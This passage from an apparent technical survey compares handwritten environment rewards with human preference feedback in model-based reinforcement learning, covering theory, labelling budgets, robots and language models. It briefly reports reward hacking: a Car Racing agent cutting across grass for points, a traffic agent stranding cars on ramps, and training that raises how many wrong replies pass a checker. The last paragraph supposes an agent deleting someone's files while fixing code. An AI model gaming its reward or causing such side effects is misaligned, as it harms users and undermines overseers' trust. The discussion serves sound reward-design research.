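The labeller chose among four predictions at a time, and each choice gave three labels, so 1,600 labels took about 533 choices. A 10-by-10 maze has at most 400 combinations of position and action, so the repair took more judgements than one such maze has transitions to learn. This suggests that the repair is useful mainly where real transitions are dangerous or impossible to collect.

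Training on random states can also make an already fairly good model worse. In Sokoban, 100,000 labels on random states raised the error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW lowered it to 0.026. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that random selection uses many labels on transitions the model had already learned, and that training on inaccurate imagined alternatives can overwrite what it had learned. Like other methods that rely on ensembles, RENEW can miss an error that all the models in its ensemble share.

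The experiments measured prediction errors and disagreement, but not whether a planning agent exploited the repaired models less. A model that is 97.2% accurate in a 10-by-10 maze could still have about 11 wrong transitions out of 400 for a planner to exploit. RENEW has also not been tried with human labellers, who would make mistakes that the program did not.

RENEW was less successful on two control tasks with continuous states, Mountain Car and Acrobot. With 100,000 labels and two predictions per comparison, choosing states at random gave lower errors than RENEW on both tasks. Disagreement within the ensemble was a less reliable sign of error on these tasks. The two predictions also tended to be close together, because the model drew them from the same bell-shaped distribution. The synthetic labeller could measure which prediction was closer to the truth, but a person might see no difference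 between them.

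## When to prefer human feedback over the environment's reward

A transition model predicts what will happen in the same way whether the reward comes from a formula or from people, so a designer can choose the source of the reward independently of the model. The choice depends on whether anyone can write a reward that matches what people want and whether people can judge the behaviour. It also depends on the time and money needed to collect labels, run real trials and change the task.

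### Writing a correct reward

If a program can measure the goal directly, the environment's reward is usually better than human feedback. It takes almost no effort to compute at each step and covers every state the agent reaches, including states that nobody foresaw.

A reward rule can be easy to write and still reward behavior that people don't want. In the version of Car Racing that Kazantzidis and colleagues used, the car gains 10 points for each new tile and loses 1 for each step on the grass. A nine-step shortcut across the grass therefore raises the score if it earns the car one tile it would not otherwise have reached. Someone who wants the car to stay on the road would not want it to take that shortcut. The model-free agent trained on this rule had the highest average score in the experiment, but it still drove on the grass after training.

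According to *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023), rewards are hard to design because tasks often have conflicting aims that a person must trade off. The paper cites reward hacking in autonomous driving and games. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) cites evidence that specialists also struggle to design rewards in Hungry-Thirsty, a small test environment where the reward is just a weighted sum of a few variables. It describes a study in which 11 practitioners chose between reward functions on behalf of a domain expert. In one condition, they also saw a coefficient that measures how well each reward's ranking of trajectories agrees with the expert's.

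A designer can also use human comparisons to test a handwritten reward instead of replacing it. Fifty plain comparisons take about six minutes at the 7 seconds per answer that Kazantzidis and colleagues measured. If the reward ranks all 50 pairs as the person did, its disagreement rate on similar pairs is below 6% with 95% confidence. If it ranks several differently, those clips show the designer what to fix. The designer should repeat the test on clips from the trained policy, because training can produce behaviour that the first clips did not include.

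It may also help to write several simple rewards instead of one general one. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), participants used sliders to tune rewards for grid worlds. They tuned either one reward for all the worlds or a separate reward for each, from which an algorithm inferred a common reward. Separate tuning took less time (p = 0.04) and led to better behaviour (p < 0.01). Failing to find a single reward that works in every environment is therefore not by itself a reason to give up on writing rewards by hand.

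### What comparisons lose in theory

In principle, learning from comparisons does not require any more interaction with the environment than learning from rewards. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) by placing a program between an ordinary learning algorithm and a person:

1. The program starts with a set of candidate rewards and a reference trajectory τ₀, which it gets by acting at random.
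2. When the algorithm asks for the reward of a trajectory τ, the program computes r(τ) − r(τ₀) under every candidate. If the candidates nearly agree, it returns one of their values without asking anyone.
3. If they disagree, the person compares τ with τ₀ many times. The program converts the share of answers favouring τ into a difference in reward.
4. The program discards the candidates that fit the answers badly.

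The algorithm then needs as many interactions as it would with true rewards, provided that it tolerates small errors in them. In an environment with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, one standard algorithm needs roughly H³SA/ε² episodes to come within ε of the best return. The person has to answer roughly

H²S²A² / (α²ε²)

queries, where α measures how informative the answers are. This number depends on how complicated the reward is, and not on how long the agent trains, but it can still be huge. For a 10-by-10 maze with four actions and 20-step episodes, the bound on queries is about 500 times the bound on episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, even if people compare single steps whose rewards differ by at most 1.

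The proof assumes that the true reward is among the candidates. It also assumes that people answer according to a known formula σ, which turns a difference in reward into a probability, and that the slope of σ is at least α. For the Bradley–Terry formula, the slope is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 for two equally good segments and close to 0 when one is obviously better:

| Largest difference in total reward | Smallest slope α | 1/α² |
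|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 26 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 23,000 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 485 million |

The number of queries grows in proportion to 1/α². When one trajectory is far better than another, nearly everyone chooses it, so the answers give almost no information about how much better it is. Comparing trajectories of similar value would mostly avoid this problem, but the program compares everything with the same τ₀. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a similar but milder penalty, since its bound on the total loss during learning matches the best bounds for comparable methods that receive rewards, apart from a factor of √κ, where κ grows as σ flattens.

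Wang and colleagues also prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify if σ is unknown, even when there are only two possible formulas for σ. For example, suppose that a good outcome is worth 1 more than a middling one under both formulas, and that the middling one is worth 2 more than a bad one under the first formula and 3 more under the second. The formulas can be chosen so that both predict the same answers for all three pairs of outcomes. But a gamble with a 70% chance of the good outcome and a 30% chance of the bad one is worth 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 more than the middling outcome under the first formula and 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 less under the second.

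When people compare whole trajectories, the program returns only one number per trajectory, so the algorithm must learn from totals. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies what an agent loses when it sees only totals. Its bounds depend on coverability, a measure of how much the states and actions visited by different policies differ. If these overlap enough for one spread of data to cover them all reasonably well, learning from totals takes at most about H times as many episodes as learning from every step's reward with a comparable method. Learning from comparisons takes the same order of episodes as learning from totals.

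Without good coverability, learning from total rewards instead of per-step rewards can take exponentially more episodes. Chen and colleagues construct two-step tasks with fully known transitions and a reward that depends on d parameters. About d²/ε² episodes are enough when the learner sees the reward for each step, but the number grows exponentially with d when it sees only the total. Comparisons give weaker information than totals, so learning from them has the same problem. A perfect transition model doesn't solve the problem, because the transitions in these tasks are already known.

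Chen and colleagues also show that an agent that first fits a reward and then explores as if that reward were correct may never collect the data that would reveal the error. Their algorithm chooses the reward and the value estimates together, favouring combinations that fit the data and have a high estimated return. Many practical methods, including the one Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017, fit the reward separately.

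Comparisons have another disadvantage when an agent learns only from recordings. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) claims the first theoretical separation between learning from rewards and learning from preferences in this setting. Its guarantee for comparisons of whole trajectories depends on how well the recordings cover the trajectories of a good policy. If one recording shows a good first half of a lap and another shows a good second half, an algorithm with rewards for every step may be able to combine them, but no recording covers the whole good lap, which is the coverage this guarantee depends on. For comparisons of single actions, it is enough for the recordings to cover the relevant states and actions.

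Labellers may also depart from the preferences the agent is supposed to satisfy. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds on the resulting loss, both of which depend on the total size of these departures. The lower bound means no algorithm can fully correct for them in every case.

One theoretical advantage of comparisons is that they can define a goal even when no reward fits people's answers. This happens when majorities prefer drive A to B, B to C and C to A. In such cases, Wang and colleagues look for a von Neumann winner, which is a policy (possibly a random one) that people prefer to any other policy at least half the time. If each majority is two-thirds, the winner chooses each drive with probability 1/3. Against drive A, it gets (1/2 + 1/3 + 2/3)/3 = 1/2 of the votes, counting a tie as half.

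### The case against labels when a sound reward exists

The theoretical guarantees allow for a great many labels. In practice, people's time usually sets the limit, and a reward fitted to their answers may still be worse than the one it replaces. Metcalf and colleagues trained a robot arm to press a button with PEBBLE, using a synthetic labeller. A score of 1 means that the agent did as well as one trained on the true reward. The answering times assume 7.1 seconds per comparison:

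| Labels | Time a person would need | Score, no mistakes | Score, 10% wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10 hours | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 20 hours | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| 20,000 | 39 hours | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Training on 20,000 labels, 10% of them wrong, led to a lower score than training on 10,000 correct ones. Scores varied a lot between runs, so small differences mean little, but every average is well below 1. Anyone who already has a sound reward for pressing the button would spend a working week labeling and get a worse result.

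Some experiments use more labels than a small team could provide. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) describes a test with 100,000 comparisons per task, which would take a person almost 200 hours to label. The comparisons came from 500 trajectories recorded while the agent was learning from the true preferences or reward. These recordings would not exist for a new task.

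Asking people to rank several clips at once could reduce the number of queries. Under the usual ranking formula, one ranking of K clips can replace about K/2 separate comparisons. Wang and colleagues warn that this gain may be an artefact, because the formula treats repeated comparisons within one ranking as independent, and a single person's judgements probably are not.

Human preference labels can be worthwhile when a written reward is correct but gives little guidance. On Enduro, an agent trained on human preferences outperformed one trained on the game's score because people rewarded partial progress before the car had overtaken anyone. A designer could also add a reward for partial progress, which may be quicker than collecting labels if progress is easy to measure.

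### Whether people can judge the behaviour

Human feedback works best when success is easy to see but hard to define, as with the backflip. It works badly when important facts, such as the forces at a robot's joints, don't appear in the clip. A sensor would be a better source of reward in those cases.

A designer can estimate how often labellers make mistakes by giving two people the same queries. If each query has a clear right answer and each person independently makes a mistake with probability e, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). DROPJ's two labellers disagreed on 23% of pairs where both clips were safe, which corresponds to an error rate of about 13% each. They disagreed on about 2% of pairs with an unsafe clip, which corresponds to an error rate of about 1%. These estimates are rough, because a disagreement about two safe clips may reflect taste and because the labellers could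 also call a tie. Agreement doesn't show that the labellers are right, because two people watching from the same bad camera angle can both mistake a fake grasp for a real one. A designer can detect such shared mistakes by including some clips whose outcome a sensor has recorded.

It is also harder to tell whether training has worked without an environmental reward. For goals that had no reward function, Christiano and colleagues could evaluate the result only qualitatively, by showing videos. A designer who relies on human feedback should therefore set aside time for people to judge the finished agent, preferably people who did not provide the training labels.

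### Real trials and changing tasks

A transition model lets people judge simulated accidents instead of real ones, whereas human feedback alone does not make real trials safer. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to cases where the agent can't try anything new in the real environment. In its algorithm, Sim-OPRL, people compare rollouts from a model fitted to existing recordings. The algorithm is optimistic when choosing comparisons that are informative about the best policy, and pessimistic about behaviour outside the recordings.

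If real trials are easy to run and harmless, it is better to use human feedback to learn the reward than to learn the transition model. Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed about a million labels to train a transition model as accurate as one trained on 1,000 observed transitions.

A transition model trained without a particular task is more valuable when the goal changes often. In the experiments of *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, an agent trained to make a simulated cheetah run forward struggled on three other tasks with the same body. An agent that explored without a task reward learned a more general model and could be trained for all four tasks on that model's predictions. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) reports a similar result for a simulated walker with several reward functions. After exploring without a task reward, agents that observed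 joint positions did as well or nearly as well as agents trained with the reward. Curiosity was the best of the exploration methods tested.

Both experiments used known reward functions for the new tasks, so they don't show that people must provide the reward. If a new goal requires changing one number in a formula, editing it takes less work than collecting human feedback. Human feedback is more useful when each user wants something slightly different and can't state it precisely, the setting Liu and colleagues had in mind for assistive robots.

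### A budget in minutes and real drives

Suppose a team wants a car that laps the track in Car Racing without leaving the road. The figures for DROPJ give a rough budget, assuming that each recorded game lasts 30 seconds, like the imagined ones, and that the team tests the finished agent on ten real drives:

| Item | Human minutes | Real drives |
|---|---|---|
| Recording drives for the transition model | 300 | 600 |
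| Driving inside the transition model | 5 | 0 |
| Answering 500 queries | 66 | 0 |
| Testing the finished agent | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 376 | 610 |

Suppose the team uses the same transition model with a handwritten reward. Writing or revising the rule takes 20 minutes, and testing each version takes ten drives. If the first version is right, the total is 325 minutes and 610 drives, which is 51 minutes less than with the answers. If the team needs three versions, the total is 375 minutes and 630 drives, about the same human time as the answers. If it needs four or more, the answers take less human time, provided that the first set of answers produces a good agent.

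In this budget, the recordings take far more time than either source of reward. But DROPJ's return and safety fell only slightly when the transition model had 25 recorded games instead of 600. With 25 games, the total falls to 89 minutes and 35 drives, and answering queries takes three-quarters of the human time. With the same transition model, a second goal would take another 76 minutes and ten drives.

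The budget does not include computation. For the harder version of the game, which has potholes and other cars, Kazantzidis and colleagues recorded 800 games and trained the world model for 42 hours on a computing cluster.

### Choosing a source

| Question | Favours the environment's reward | Favours human feedback | Quick check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone write or measure the reward? | A program can detect success itself | People recognise success but can't define it | List ways to score well without doing the job |
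| Does the reward match what people want? | It ranks clips as people do, even after training | It still ranks clips wrongly after several revisions | Ask for 50 comparisons |
| What does a real trial cost? | Trials are cheap and harmless | Trials are dangerous, but people can judge imagined ones | Count unsafe steps in a short pilot |
| How many labels can people give? | Far fewer than the task needs | Enough for the task, often a few hundred if it is simple | Time 20 answers and multiply |
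| Can people judge the behaviour? | The important facts are invisible or need measuring | A clip shows success and failure clearly | Give two people the same queries |
| How often does the goal change? | A new goal means changing a number | Each user has a goal that is hard to state | Estimate the cost of the second goal |

Some of these conditions matter more than others. Having plenty of time to label behaviour doesn't help if people can't judge it. Dangerous trials are mainly a reason to use a transition model, which works with either source of reward.

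### A missing experiment

The most direct test of these conditions would fix the transition model, the recordings and the planner, and change only whether the reward comes from a scoring rule or from people. No published experiment seems to have done this. Liu and colleagues compared MoP-RL only with PEBBLE, which also learns from preferences. Kazantzidis and colleagues used the same world model with several kinds of human feedback, but not with the game's score.

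The paper's nearest comparison is between the model-free agent trained on the score and an agent trained on ordinary comparisons with ties allowed. The second agent's return was lower overall (p = 0.04) but came close to the first agent's average in some episodes. Because only the second agent had a world model, the difference in return does not isolate the effect of the reward source.

A synthetic labeller would make the missing experiment easier to run, but Kazantzidis and colleagues point out that the game's scoring rule applies to states of the real game, while the imagined clips consist of compressed states with no exact counterpart there. They therefore used people. To add the score as a source of reward, an experimenter would have to record it during the original drives and fit a reward predictor to it, as DreamerV3 does.

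### Games and simulators

Yu and colleagues note that research environments usually come with a reward, while many real applications have no reward or one that is hard to specify. In a game where the aim is to win, the score is the goal, so human comparisons can only approximate a reward the agent already receives. Recent progress in these settings has come mainly from better transition models and exploration. Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in Minecraft in 2025 after practising only inside its learned model of the game, and the optimistic version of DreamerV3 improved results on control tasks with sparse rewards in 2026.

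A simulator of a real activity needs more care, because a programmer chose its score to represent the activity's purpose. The traffic simulator that Laidlaw and colleagues studied reported average speed correctly, but an agent that maximised that speed left cars waiting on the ramps. People's comparisons help check whether the score still matches the purpose after training. They also help when someone wants a behaviour that the score ignores, such as keeping level with other cars in Enduro.

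### Robots in homes and factories

A robot that unlocks a door receives no reward unless someone installs a sensor or trains a program to recognise success. Learned rewards can fill this gap, and they do not have to start from nothing. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that adds a correction learned from comparisons to an imperfect handwritten reward:

r̂(s, a) = handwritten reward + learned correction

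On two simulated tasks, unlocking a door and pressing a button, agents trained on only the handwritten part of the reward succeeded at most 60% of the time. With the correction learned from human comparisons, they reached 100%, ahead of PEBBLE. They still reached 100% when the researchers reversed the sign of the handwritten part, because the correction canceled it out. Comparisons can therefore make up for a bad reward formula. With no handwritten part, the method started more slowly than PEBBLE, which explores before anyone answers queries.

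When the environment's reward is mostly right, it is safer to add the learned reward with a small, fixed weight. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2 for an agent that must reach a goal without collisions. If the learned reward lies between −1 and 1, a weight of 0.1 means it can change each step's reward by at most 0.1. This limits both the harm bad labels can do and the errors good labels can correct.

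*Robometer* (2026) aims to build a reward model that works across many robot tasks, so that a new task needs little or no labelling. The model learns to predict how far a task has progressed and which of two trajectories is better. In a controlled test with 1,709 demonstrations, adding the comparisons to training improved the model's ranking of policies on familiar simulated tasks and on a separate set meant to differ from the training data. On two tasks, policies trained with a version of the model also trained on failures learned from fewer attempts than policies trained on a sparse success reward. In another setup, the reward model detected success and moved the robot to the next stage, and people only had to reset the scene.

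A world model can also choose among plans that another policy proposes. In Alrasheed and colleagues' robot arm experiments, this raised the success rate from 65% to 77%, but only when the target images were close enough to guide the choice. A learned reward that measures progress might work better over longer distances, but they did not test one.

### Language models

When a language model writes a single reply, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The next state is the same text with that token added, so the transition function is known exactly:

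T(s′ | s, a) = 1 if s′ is s followed by a, and 0 otherwise

When a language model writes a summary or a piece of advice, the reward is the only unknown, so a learned transition model would add nothing. Quality is a matter of judgement in these tasks, which makes people's comparisons a natural source for the reward. Yu and colleagues cite InstructGPT, a language model trained with human feedback, as evidence that reinforcement learning is useful for matching models to people's intentions. The drawback is that further training can over-optimise the learned reward.

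A program can check some other replies, such as the answer to a calculation or code that has to pass tests. Researchers call a reward based on this kind of check a verifiable reward. If training generates a million replies, a program can check every one, while people would need about 2,000 hours to compare a million pairs.

A checking program can also be wrong, and its errors matter most on hard tasks. Suppose a share p of the replies is correct, and the program accepts every correct reply and a share f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted replies that are really correct is

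p / [p + (1 − p) f]

Suppose an automatic check accepts every correct reply and 2% of incorrect ones. If half of all replies are correct, 98% of the accepted replies are correct, but if only 5% of all replies are correct, this falls to 72%. Training may increase the share of incorrect replies that pass, because they earn the same reward as correct ones. People can help by inspecting a sample of the accepted replies. They can also compare replies that have all passed the check, for example to choose the clearest of several correct programs.

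An agent that uses tools again faces an unknown environment. A web page, a database or another person determines what it sees next, so appending its own tokens no longer gives the whole next state. WM-PPO's gains on household and science tasks in 2026 suggest that a learned transition model can help such agents.

A final check on a long task gives one number for the whole episode, like the totals that Chen and colleagues studied, so the agent has to work out which steps helped. The check may also miss side effects. If an agent deletes someone's files while fixing a program, a test that only runs the program will still give the full reward. A person reading the record of the agent's actions could prefer an attempt without the deletion, but only if they noticed that one command among perhaps hundreds.
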